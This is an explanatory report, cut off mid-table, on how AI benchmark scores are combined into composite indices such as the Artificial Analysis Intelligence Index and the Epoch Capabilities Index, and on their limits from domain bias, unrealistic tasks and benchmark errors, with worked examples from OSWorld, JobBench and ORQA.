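# Limits of combined AI benchmark scores: realism, domain bias and benchmark errors

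## How benchmark scores are combined into one capability number

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Each task is called an item. An item might be a multiple-choice question about chemistry, or a fault in real software that the model has to repair well enough to pass an automatic test. A model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right, although some benchmarks give partial credit. GSM8K, for example, consists of school-level arithmetic word problems. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when it came out in March 2023, scores 92% on it in data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

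A composite score combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number. Many broad claims about AI, such as that one model is the most capable or that progress has sped up, rest on composite scores. Two well-known examples are the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which is a weighted average, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, which comes from a statistical fit. Neither organisation can observe capability directly. Both indices are calculated only from benchmark scores, so faults in the benchmarks affect both, and how they do so depends on how the scores are combined.

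### Why people combine scores

A benchmark can distinguish between models only when their scores fall in the middle of its range. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, which left later models only eight points of possible improvement. Such a benchmark is saturated, meaning that leading models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. A benchmark can also be too hard to separate models. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4 and Llama 3-8B, a far smaller and weaker model from Meta, both scored 1%. Because models now pass through the middle of a benchmark's range quickly, tracking progress over five years requires combining several benchmarks.

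The other reason is that many scores are missing. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 that a complete table would contain. Two models from different years or companies may well have no benchmark in common, and then their scores alone do not show which is better.

There is also some evidence that a composite score predicts other measurements better than a single benchmark does. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon: the length of the tasks it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long they take a human. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their composite score to the logarithm of the time horizon, using a random sample of about 60% of the models with a METR estimate, and tested it on the rest. The composite score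 reached an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test was 0.62. Six of those benchmarks beat the composite score, but each had data for at most 13 models, about half as many as the composite score had. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so the result is encouraging for software but provides little evidence about other work.

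### The weighted average

The simplest composite score is a weighted average. Its developers choose the benchmarks, decide how much each should count and run every model on all of them. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of its index uses nine benchmarks in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the score.

| Category | Benchmark | What the model has to do | Items | Weight |
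| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce files for long business projects | 91 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across simulated office apps | 657 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions on long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of open-source projects | 132 | 15% |
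| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks at a computer's command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Complete scientific tasks at the command line | 70 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions without inventing answers | 3,000 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard exam questions from many fields | 1,000 | 10% |

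Each result must be expressed as a number between 0 and 1 before it is averaged. For most of the nine benchmarks, the result is already a share of items, which falls in that range. AA-Omniscience accounts for 15% of the weight in the average, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the rate at which the model gives false answers.

AA-Briefcase is harder to include because its result is an Elo rating, as used in chess, computed from head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. GPT-5.5 at its medium setting is assigned a rating of 1,000, which converts to 0.25 and adds 3.75 points to the 0-to-100 index. A gain of 100 Elo points is worth 0.75 index points. The data provide no basis for choosing 2,000 over 1,000 as the divisor, though dividing by 1,000 would make the same gain worth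 1.5 points.

Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who keeps an online gallery of model designs, gives the category scores of many models, and one of them shows how little there is to the final step. On 2 November 2026 Mistral Large 4 had 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. The average of the four is 26.05, and the model's published total was 26.0. (The match will not always be this close, because Artificial Analysis freezes a model's Briefcase rating in the total when it adds the model, while the rating on the model's page can still move.)

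The weights are judgements about what matters, and one merit of this method is that anyone can see them. They have some odd results, such as a single problem in the hard subset of CritPt being worth a quarter of an index point, as much as 25 questions in HLE-Diamond. A benchmark's influence on a ranking depends on both its stated weight and how widely the models' scores on it vary.

A weighted average requires a result for every model on every benchmark. Artificial Analysis gets these results by running the tests itself, under the same conditions for all models, but it has to test the models again whenever the benchmarks change. When Raschka updated his gallery at the start of November 2026, 87 of its models had a page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 of those had a total under version 5.0. He keeps totals from the previous version in a separate field because a difference between versions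 may come from the new tests as much as from the models.

### The fitted scale

A fitted scale copes with the holes. It treats the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark as unknown numbers, and estimates all of them together from whatever scores exist. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners use a technique called item response theory to compare students who sat different exams. Ho and colleagues, a group from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, use this equation:

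score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, following an S-shaped curve. If C equals D, the expression inside σ is zero and the score is 50%. So a benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50%, and its slope is how sharply scores rise around that point.

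A model with a capability of 2.0 should score 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 1.5, because the gap between capability and difficulty is 0.5, 0.5 times 4 is 2, and σ(2) is 0.88. If the difficulty is 2.5 and the slope is the same, the gap is −0.5 and the model should score 12%. If the difficulty is 4.0, it should score 0.03%, which means zero items right on any benchmark of ordinary size. A model with a capability of 1.0 would also get zero there, because very different models get the same result at the flat ends of the S.

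The equation can also be used in reverse, to calculate how far a model is above or below a benchmark from the model's score and the benchmark's slope. This makes it possible to compare two models that share no benchmark. Suppose there is an easier benchmark and a harder one, both with a slope of 4, and three models with the following scores.

| Model | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
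| --- | --- | --- |
| P | 73% | none |
| Q | none | 27% |
| R | 88% | 12% |

The scores of P and Q alone don't show which is more capable, because Q's much lower score may reflect a much harder benchmark. R took both benchmarks, so its scores can be used to compare their difficulty. R's 88% on the easier benchmark places it half a unit above that benchmark, and its 12% on the harder one places it half a unit below, so the harder benchmark is one unit above the easier one. P's 73% places it a quarter of a unit above the easier benchmark, and Q's 27% places it a quarter of a unit below the harder one. Q is therefore half a unit more capable than P, despite scoring 46 points lower. If the easier benchmark has a difficulty of 1.5, then P's capability is 1.75, R's is 2.0 and Q's is 2.25.

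In practice, benchmarks have to be linked through many models, because some links are weak. In Epoch AI's data, Llama 2-70B has a score of 70% on GSM8K but no recorded score on OTIS Mock AIME, while GPT-5 has 87% on OTIS Mock AIME but none on GSM8K. GPT-4 has scores on both, 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, but it links them weakly because its 1% lies on the flat end of the curve relating capability to score. With a slope of 4, the difference between 1% and 2% corresponds to about 0.18 units of capability, whereas the difference between 50% and 51% corresponds to 0.01. A score near the floor or ceiling therefore gives only a rough estimate of a model's capability. Benchmarks of intermediate difficulty, on which models score in the middle of the range, link the two more securely.

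The example took the slopes as known. Ho and colleagues had to estimate them too, which meant finding 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes from 1,324 scores, or about five scores for every unknown. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, to keep enough overlap. They then used least squares, in which a computer searches for the values that make the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. They also added a small penalty to discourage extreme values. The search takes a few seconds. It doesn't use release dates or the amount of computing power that went into training, which matters for anyone who later wants to study how capability has grown with either.

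No amount of data can settle where the scale starts or how large its units are. In the example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Setting both slopes to 2 instead of 4 and doubling every distance also fits the scores exactly as well, but the harder benchmark is then two units above the easier one, and Q is one unit above P. Ho and colleagues therefore anchor the scale to one benchmark, a 2019 set of sentence puzzles called WinoGrande, by fixing its difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. On the resulting scale, Claude 2.0 has a capability of 1.40, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65.

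Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on these benchmarks yet, so most of the data lie on the flat lower end of the curve.

The equation's strongest assumption is that a model has only one capability. Ho and colleagues say this is false, but they adopted it to see how well the simplest version would work. Its predictions are fairly accurate, with an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The errors differ between developers. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires a model to interpret images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic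 and Google optimise their models for different things. Two models with the same composite score can therefore differ a good deal on a particular task.

### How the ECI numbers its scale

Capability values such as GPT-5's 2.65 are inconvenient to use, so Epoch AI rescales them linearly, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released by Anthropic in June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Ho and colleagues' units, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81, which is 0.84 below GPT-5. That gap equals 20 ECI points, so one unit is worth about 24 points. GPT-4, at 1.60, should therefore score about 125. In a later Epoch AI table, which includes more data, GPT-4 is at 126.

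Slopes change along with the units, so the slope of 4 in the worked example becomes about 0.17 per ECI point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21, with a difficulty of 145.4 for both. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty more sharply than WeirdML does, but it saturates sooner and covers a narrower range.

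According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the fit now covers 59 benchmarks and gives an ECI for 264 models. The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, outside leaderboards and developers' reports. Developers can choose to report only favorable results, and Epoch AI relies on the other two sources to dilute this bias. Where a model has several scores on one benchmark, for instance with different amounts of thinking time, Epoch AI takes the highest. It rescales benchmarks on which guessing earns points, so that a score of 25% on questions with four options counts as zero. A model needs at least four benchmark scores to enter the fit. In the current version, those four must lie between 10% and 90% after rescaling, which excludes models whose only results are on the flat ends of the curves.

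In November 2026 Epoch AI kept the equation but replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which returns a range of plausible values for each unknown instead of a single best value. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes the main gain as better-justified uncertainty and direct comparison between models. All the benchmarks together now fix the scale, replacing WinoGrande as the anchor. Their difficulties must add up to zero and their slopes must have a geometric mean of one, and the conversion to 130 and 150 comes afterwards. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the change moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

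Epoch AI was free to choose any two reference points for the ECI scale, so an ECI score means nothing by itself. GPT-5's 150 is about 15% more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but it would be 67% more if Epoch AI had chosen 50 and 30, with the same data and the same fit. It is therefore meaningless to say that GPT-5 is "15% more capable". Differences between scores can still be compared with each other. Bogaart and colleagues give 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest ECI up to its release in November 2026. That is 24 points above GPT-5, or 1.2 times the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and this ratio would be the same whichever two reference points Epoch AI had chosen.

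A gain of ten ECI points multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark (its share of right answers divided by its share of wrong ones) by the same factor wherever the model starts. The factor is about 8 for ARC-AGI and a little over 2 for WeirdML. A step from 100 to 110 is equal to a step from 140 to 150 in this sense because of the choice of S-curve. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. Nobody has measured whether the two steps matter equally to a person who uses the models.

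Ho and colleagues suggest interpreting score differences by comparing them with the gaps between well-known models. GPT-5 scores about one unit higher than GPT-4 on their scale, or 25 ECI points, and o1-mini at its high setting scores roughly halfway between them. They also relate score differences to METR's time horizon. In their fit, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units, or about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI's rule of thumb when it launched the index was a doubling for every 5 points. Both figures are based on models from 2025 and earlier.

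A small difference in scores may not show which model is ahead. Before the change of method, Epoch AI gave GPT-4 a 90% interval from 121 to 130, so its distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet was uncertain by several points. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The new method also lets Epoch AI estimate the chance that one model is ahead of another. Bogaart and colleagues put it at 72% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5, and at 99% for Astra over Claude Fable 5.1.

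A model's value can also change when the model has not, because Epoch AI fits all the data jointly and each new score can shift the other values. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 166, but by 11 November its value was 169. Comparisons have to use values from the same fit, since combining the older figure for Astra with the newer one for Fable 5.2 would give a gap of eight points instead of five.

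### Limits that the number inherits

Ho and colleagues list weaknesses that a fitted scale inherits from its benchmarks, all of which a weighted average inherits too. Benchmarks are often unrealistic, with tasks, settings and grading that do not closely match the work they represent. They test far less than the full range of economically useful tasks, and their weighting of subjects probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Some have high error rates, and their faulty items limit the score that even a perfect model could reach. Scores also depend heavily on the prompt, the computing power available for each answer and the scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts). In tests, all of these often differ from what people have when they use AI products.

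## Checking how much paid work the benchmarks cover

Researchers measure how much paid work a set of benchmarks covers by comparing the benchmarks with an official list of what people do for a living. Most use O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks that people in those occupations carry out. It also groups similar tasks into 2,087 "detailed work activities", such as writing computer programming code.

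The researcher first decides which part of the list matters, for instance all work or only work done at a computer. They then map each benchmark item to the occupations or activities it belongs to, and compare each field's share of the items with its share of employment and of pay. A field with 40% of the items and 5% of the jobs has eight times as many items as its employment would justify.

In a composite score, the weight of the items matters more than their number. For example, one physics problem in the Artificial Analysis index counts as much as 25 exam questions.

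### What 43 agent benchmarks contain

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) checked how much paid work 43 benchmarks cover. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks in total, and all of them test agents, meaning AI systems that work through a task step by step in an environment such as a web browser. The study therefore leaves out exam-style benchmarks, which are also included in many composite scores.

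The researchers grouped the work in O\*NET by 23 job families, such as management or legal work, and separately by 41 general skills, such as getting information. They took employment and pay data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. To estimate employment for a skill, they weighted the number of workers in each occupation by the skill's importance there, so the result is a rough measure of importance, not a head count.

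GPT-5 did the mapping by reading each task's instructions and the list, then naming every field and skill the task involved. To save money, the researchers drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five until new batches added almost no new fields or skills, which left 10,288 tasks to map. GPT-5 found a valid field for 91.2% of them and a valid skill for 95.5%. In a manual check of 90 random examples, two annotators and GPT-5 agreed on 90.9% of the fields and 89.3% of the skills. (The paper's appendix describes a larger check, with three annotators and 20 examples per benchmark, and gives agreement rates of 92% and 93%.) Vague tasks caused most of the disagreements. For example, building a music recommendation system could count as media work or programming.

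Computer and mathematical work is over-represented in the benchmarks, but estimates of how much differ. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites Wang and colleagues for the figure that this work receives 39.7% of benchmarking effort. Wang and colleagues put its share of US employment at 7.6%, which makes it over-represented about fivefold. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* puts its share of US jobs at 3.5%, which makes it over-represented about elevenfold.

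Management is the clearest case of an underrepresented field. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of its work is digital, yet it accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the United States had 11.1 million employees in management occupations in May 2025, with a mean wage of $145,260. They made up 7.2% of all employees and received 14.9% of all pay. Management's share of the examples is therefore about a fifth of its share of employment and less than a tenth of its share of pay. Legal work (70% digital) has 0.3% of the examples, and architecture and engineering (71% digital) has 0.7%.

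The benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. Many of the tasks involve getting information or working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. Few involve interacting with other people, although most jobs require it. Wang and colleagues attribute both patterns to convenience, since developers favour work they can describe in a short instruction and check automatically.

Their headline coverage figures, 56.5% of fields and 85.4% of skills, look better than this. The field figure appears to mean that 13 of the 23 job families have at least one task, because every field percentage in their results is a multiple of 1/23. On that measure, a family with 0.3% of the examples counts as much as one with 40%.

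The shares also depend on how the tasks were sampled. Three very large benchmarks, WorkArena, WebShop and ColBench, contain 68% of the 72,342 tasks but only 14% of the 10,288 that GPT-5 mapped. Sampling a smaller fraction of their tasks is a sensible way to keep them from outweighing the other 40 benchmarks, but it makes the shares closer to an average over benchmarks than to a count of all tasks.

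Coverage is lower under a stricter mapping rule. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, assigned 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 skills by what each one primarily measures. He found no benchmarks for the physical and managerial skills. GPT-5 could attach every relevant skill to a single task, which probably explains part of the difference.

### Tests for the missing work

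Wan and colleagues tried to fill the gaps by building a separate benchmark for each detailed work activity. They started with 4,499,105 public conversations between people and chatbots. Comparing every conversation with every activity would have cost too much, so they picked the 200 activities that seemed to have the most relevant conversations. For each O\*NET task under those activities, they retrieved the 300 most similar conversations and used language models to discard those that didn't fit, along with homework and jokes. Activities with at least 50 remaining queries got a benchmark. There were 143 of these, or 6.9% of all detailed work activities. When the researchers checked 50 of the matches by hand, 91% were right.

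Those 143 activities account for 31.3% of the Claude usage that Anthropic could assign to a work activity, and 27.4% of all Claude usage, so use is evidently concentrated in a small part of the list. The two most frequent activities, improving software and tutoring students, are not among the 143, although activities closely related to each are. An exhaustive search of public conversations would have cost about 300 times as much and, by the researchers' estimate, would have found enough queries for 806 activities, or 38.6% of the list. Public conversations therefore can't supply tests for most kinds of work.

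For the remaining activities, they had GPT-5-mini play a worker sharing a prompt that had saved time on the task, and had GPT-5.2 check that the prompt was realistic and answerable. All 2,087 activities then had queries. They report results for 226 benchmarks: 143 from real conversations, 40 synthetic ones for activities, and 43 synthetic ones for the occupations in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. AI models wrote and checked the questions in the synthetic benchmarks, and a language model graded the answers in all 226 by comparing them with those of o3-mini, an older OpenAI model.

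*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) takes its questions from documents that govern an occupation, such as safety rules and licensing standards. Its 480 multiple-choice questions cover 116 occupations, including butchers, electricians and flight attendants, in 21 major groups. Seventeen of the questions (3.5%) are about computer and mathematical occupations. Without web search, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 62.4% right, and GPT-5.4 got 60.3%. With web search, the leading models reached 78% to 80%, so many of their errors without it came from lacking facts they could look up.

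GPT-5.4 answered no questions correctly for actuaries, sheet metal workers, or fish and game wardens. An overall score hides such failures, but each of these occupations has only three or four questions, so the results are weak evidence about any one of them. A model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly would miss all three questions for an occupation about 6% of the time, so with roughly a hundred occupations, a few zeros would turn up by luck. The balance between fields is also imperfect, as some fields have few suitable documents. Krishnan and colleagues meant to allot questions by each group's share of national pay, but management has 21 questions, or 4.4%, and food preparation has one.

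Li, Feng and colleagues' *JobBench* (2026) used workers' preferences to choose its tasks. It draws on a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties. The researchers kept 35 occupations with an average rating above 3 out of 5 and high total wages, and built 130 tasks, half of them deliberately easier. Reporters most wanted help with checking facts across sources, so one task is to compare several years of water-quality data and assemble an editorial package from the findings. The corresponding GDPval task is to edit an article from a prepared packet of sources. Of the 36 combinations of model and scaffold tested by May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code did best, scoring 45.9% on the harder half of the tasks.

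### How the weighting can reverse a ranking

JobBench's scores by field show how changing the weight of each field can change which model ranks higher. In the benchmark's harder half, business and finance has 14 tasks and management has 8. GPT-5.4, run in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, scored 38.2 in business and finance and 23.5 in management. Claude Opus 4.6, run in Claude Code, scored 33.7 and 29.2.

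If every task counts equally, business and finance gets 14/22 of the weight, or 64%. GPT-5.4 then leads with a composite score of 0.64 × 38.2 + 0.36 × 23.5, or about 32.9.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports 10.5 million employees in business and finance, with a mean wage of $95,230, and 11.1 million in management, with a mean wage of $145,260. Multiplying employment by mean wage gives total pay of about $1.00 trillion for business and finance and $1.62 trillion for management. Weighting the two fields by total pay gives management 62% of the weight and puts Opus 4.6 in the lead.

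| Weighted by | Business and finance | Management | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of tasks | 64% | 36% | 32.9 | 32.1 |
| Employment | 49% | 51% | 30.6 | 31.4 |
| Total pay | 38% | 62% | 29.1 | 30.9 |

GPT-5.4 is 4.5 points ahead in business and finance, and Opus 4.6 is 5.7 points ahead in management. Changing the weights alone therefore puts Opus 4.6 ahead overall once management's weight passes 4.5/(4.5 + 5.7), or 44%.

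The example doesn't show which model is better at office work. It uses 22 tasks, and the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The pay figures cover whole fields, but the eight management tasks come from only four occupations. The example also uses two fields that suit its purpose, while over all 65 harder tasks, GPT-5.4 leads by 38.9 to 36.7.

Reweighting can reverse the order of two models only if their totals are similar and they lead in different fields, and often there is no such pair. When Krishnan and colleagues reweighted ORQA by pay, the scores of the top three models rose by about four or five points and their order stayed the same. The top models in ORQA tend to get the same questions right (the correlation between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 is 0.94), so reweighting can do little to change their order. If scores by field are available, anyone using a composite score can try several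 defensible sets of weights in a few minutes and check whether the conclusion changes.

### Choosing the yardstick

Benchmark coverage can also be compared with how people actually use AI, which can differ from where employment and pay are concentrated. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) reports exposure scores for 756 occupations from the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude. The median score is zero, and only 67 occupations score above 0.30. Computer programmers score highest, at 0.745, followed by customer service representatives at 0.701. A heavy emphasis on programming looks much less like an error when judged by current AI use.

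But people mostly use AI for what it already does well. Wan and colleagues simulated workers using a chatbot and identified 7,159 tasks on which it could save at least a quarter of the time. Claude was used little or not at all for 79.4% of those tasks. Benchmarks matched to current use would leave out most of that work and would be a poor guide to what models might do next. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's usage measure relies partly on earlier GPT-4 judgements about which tasks AI could help with, as well as on observed use. If GPT-4 classified a task as one AI couldn't help with, observed use alone can't give that task a positive value.

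The right measure of coverage depends on the claim. Employment suits claims about how many workers AI could affect, and pay suits claims about economic value. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for both exclude the self-employed and most of agriculture. For a company choosing a model, its own mix of tasks is a better measure than any national figure. Hudson, who works at a bank, regrouped public benchmarks into 38 areas of banking for this reason.

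Whether the target should include physical work also depends on the claim. It would be unreasonable to mark down a chatbot benchmark for leaving out physical work, but a claim that AI can do most jobs has to count the 6.4 million people in the United States who work in construction and extraction. Wang and colleagues kept physical work in their lists and included two benchmarks of physical tasks, but they advise caution about those results because the instructions in such benchmarks are often as simple as "pick up trash".

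Restricting the target to computer work doesn't settle its size, because researchers define computer work differently. Wang and colleagues count 5,806 O\*NET tasks in 743 occupations as involving computer use. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) counts 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations that digital agents might assist or automate. The same benchmarks would cover a much larger share of the shorter list.

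A bigger weakness is that items can belong to an occupation without testing much of the job. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) counts how many of an occupation's relevant work activities its items reach. The 117 items for procurement clerks reach one of ten activities, and the 114 for economists reach two of ten. The models' average scores for these occupations, 0.83 and 0.88, therefore cover only a small part of each job. A task that looks suitable for AI can also depend on things that a written item leaves out. *Who Counts as Exposed?* lists physical access, real-time interaction, exact execution and responsibility for the consequences. Mapping can therefore identify fields that are missing from the benchmarks, but it gives only something like an upper limit on how much of the other fields they test.

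### Predicting work that the benchmarks do not contain

A benchmark can still predict performance in jobs it doesn't cover, just as a school exam can predict success in work it doesn't test. If the same few abilities underlie most computer work, testing them in programming may be enough. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* identifies five broad skills (data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design) that together are relevant to 71.9% of the tasks in its 287 occupations.

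Some results support the reply. Wan and colleagues compared synthetic benchmarks for 20 activities that appeared in their real conversations with synthetic benchmarks for 20 that did not. Model rankings on the two sets had an average correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. ORQA's ranking has a correlation of 0.90 with GDPval's, but that comparison covers only five models.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Wan and colleagues made both sets with the same method and scored them with the same kind of AI judge. When they compared synthetic with real queries for the same activities, the correlation fell to 0.67. Changing how they made the questions apparently changed the ranking more than changing the type of work did. Test results also tend to correlate when the models span a wide range of ability, since almost any test will put GPT-5.4 above GPT-3.5.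 That is little evidence that a test can separate two current models.

A ranking also doesn't show how well a model does a job, and two benchmarks can rank models similarly but differ on which occupations the models handle well. Lawyers are among the occupations where models do best on GDPval, but the average ORQA score for lawyers is 42.2%. Nurse practitioners have low GDPval results but average 82.8% on ORQA. GDPval tests long documents while ORQA tests specific rules, and ORQA has only a handful of questions for each occupation. Even so, someone using the two benchmarks to judge whether AI is ready for legal work would reach opposite conclusions.

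For a convincing test of whether the missing coverage matters, researchers could fit a composite score without any legal or management items, use it to predict each model's score on new tasks from those fields, and publish the predictions before running the models. Practising lawyers and managers would grade the work. The models should be close in general ability, and the predictions should include their actual scores as well as their ranking. If the prediction errors were smaller than the differences between the models, and adding legal items to the composite score hardly reduced those errors, the missing coverage would matter little for legal work.

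The closest existing result is mild evidence against this. Wan and colleagues compared how well their occupation benchmarks and general capability benchmarks predicted GDPval scores for the same occupations. The occupation benchmarks did as well or better in most comparisons, with an average correlation of 0.67. Items from the right occupation seem to add some information that general benchmarks lack, even when AI models write them all. The full set covered 43 occupations and cost less than $1,000 to produce.

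## Checking whether the tasks resemble the work they stand for

Even where benchmarks cover a field, their tasks, settings and grading may be unrealistic. A task can come from a real client and still run in a setting no professional would choose, so checking six features separately is more useful than calling a whole benchmark realistic or artificial. These features are where the task came from, how much context the model gets, how long the work takes a person, which tools and scaffold the model has, how much computation it uses, and who or what grades the result.

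### Six features to check

The most realistic tasks come from work that somebody has already paid for. Many developers instead ask experts to invent tasks like those in their jobs, and the invented tasks can differ from the real work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three benchmarks of professional work. One of them, APEX-Agents, has tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, but its developers then used language models to make the tasks harder. Brand and Burnham couldn't tell how far this took the tasks from ordinary work.

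An office worker has to work out the context of a task, including which files matter, what company policy requires and what the manager really wants, whereas most benchmarks give the model exactly what it needs. APEX-Agents adds duplicate files and half-finished projects from other clients to make its tasks messier. But in all three benchmarks, the model gets one prompt and submits one result, and it cannot ask questions or respond to comments.

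How long a task takes a person roughly indicates how much of a job it represents. A score applies to a model with the tools and computation it used in the test. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65, but according to O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, it averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. Someone who uses the same model for quick answers has no reason to expect the same performance.

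Grading matters because an automatic check covers only what its developer thought to check, while a client can reject work for any reason. Unrealistic features can bias a score in either direction. Tidy files make a task easier than the real work, and a clumsy scaffold makes it harder.

### OSWorld

OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a computer. The model receives an instruction and a virtual machine running Ubuntu Linux, and writes short commands to move the mouse and press keys. A program then checks the final state of the machine. For a 2025 review, Epoch AI had one researcher categorise all 361 tasks and another check a random sample.

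The tasks come from the benchmark's developers, online forums and tutorials, and Epoch AI found them typical of what people do on computers, such as adding page numbers to a document. But they are short. The median task needs six clicks, text entries or keyboard commands, and only about 12% need more than 20. Human testers took a median of two minutes per task. A high score therefore shows that a model can carry out short sequences of steps, but not whether it can combine them to complete work that takes several hours.

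Many of the tasks require little or no use of a graphical interface, meaning windows, menus and buttons. About 15% need only text commands typed in a terminal. In another 30%, the model can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts, for example by filling a spreadsheet's blank cells with a few lines of code. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become better at using a graphical interface. Suppose a model starts with a 40% success rate on every type of task. If its rate rises to 90% on the 45% of tasks where code helps and stays the same on the rest, its overall score rises to 62.5% without any improvement in its use of windows and menus.

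The benchmark's developers also rewrote most of its instructions in July 2025 and had changed about another 10% by the time of the review. If a correction makes an impossible task possible, a newer model can score higher without being more capable. About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites. One task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York next weekend. It is scored by checking for elements at exact positions in a TripAdvisor page, so a redesign of the page would make the task unsolvable.

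Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. Some checks are too strict. A model asked to find rental cars "from the 10th to the 11th" passes only if it also sets both times to noon, which the instruction doesn't mention. Other checks are too lax. One task starts with a spreadsheet at 260% zoom and asks the model to zoom out "a little bit", but the check accepts any lower figure, including an unreadable 10%.

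Models now do very well on OSWorld. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed a top score of 90.2% in August, and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% without a separate tool for running code. Human testers scored 72% on the original version. Fable 5's result is good evidence that models can work through a screen, although a model without coding tools can still open a terminal on that screen and type commands, as Epoch AI saw some models do.

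The score doesn't include speed. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) found that leading agents could take tens of minutes over tasks that take people a few minutes, mostly because the agents repeatedly call a large model to plan and check their work. A user waiting at the screen would consider that a serious fault. The successor benchmark addresses task length instead. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, nearly 50 times as long as tasks in the original benchmark. Each task has many checkpoints and counts as complete only if the model passes all of them.

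### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree

Two benchmarks of professional work released in 2025 seemed to support opposite conclusions. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best model matched or beat a professional on 47.6% of tasks. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built from freelance projects, the best AI agent scored 2.5%. The gap also appears within a single model, GPT-5.2, which scored 71% on GDPval at its extra-high setting and 2.5% on the RLI at its medium setting.

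| Feature | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Experts wrote tasks based on their jobs | Mostly projects that freelancers had already completed |
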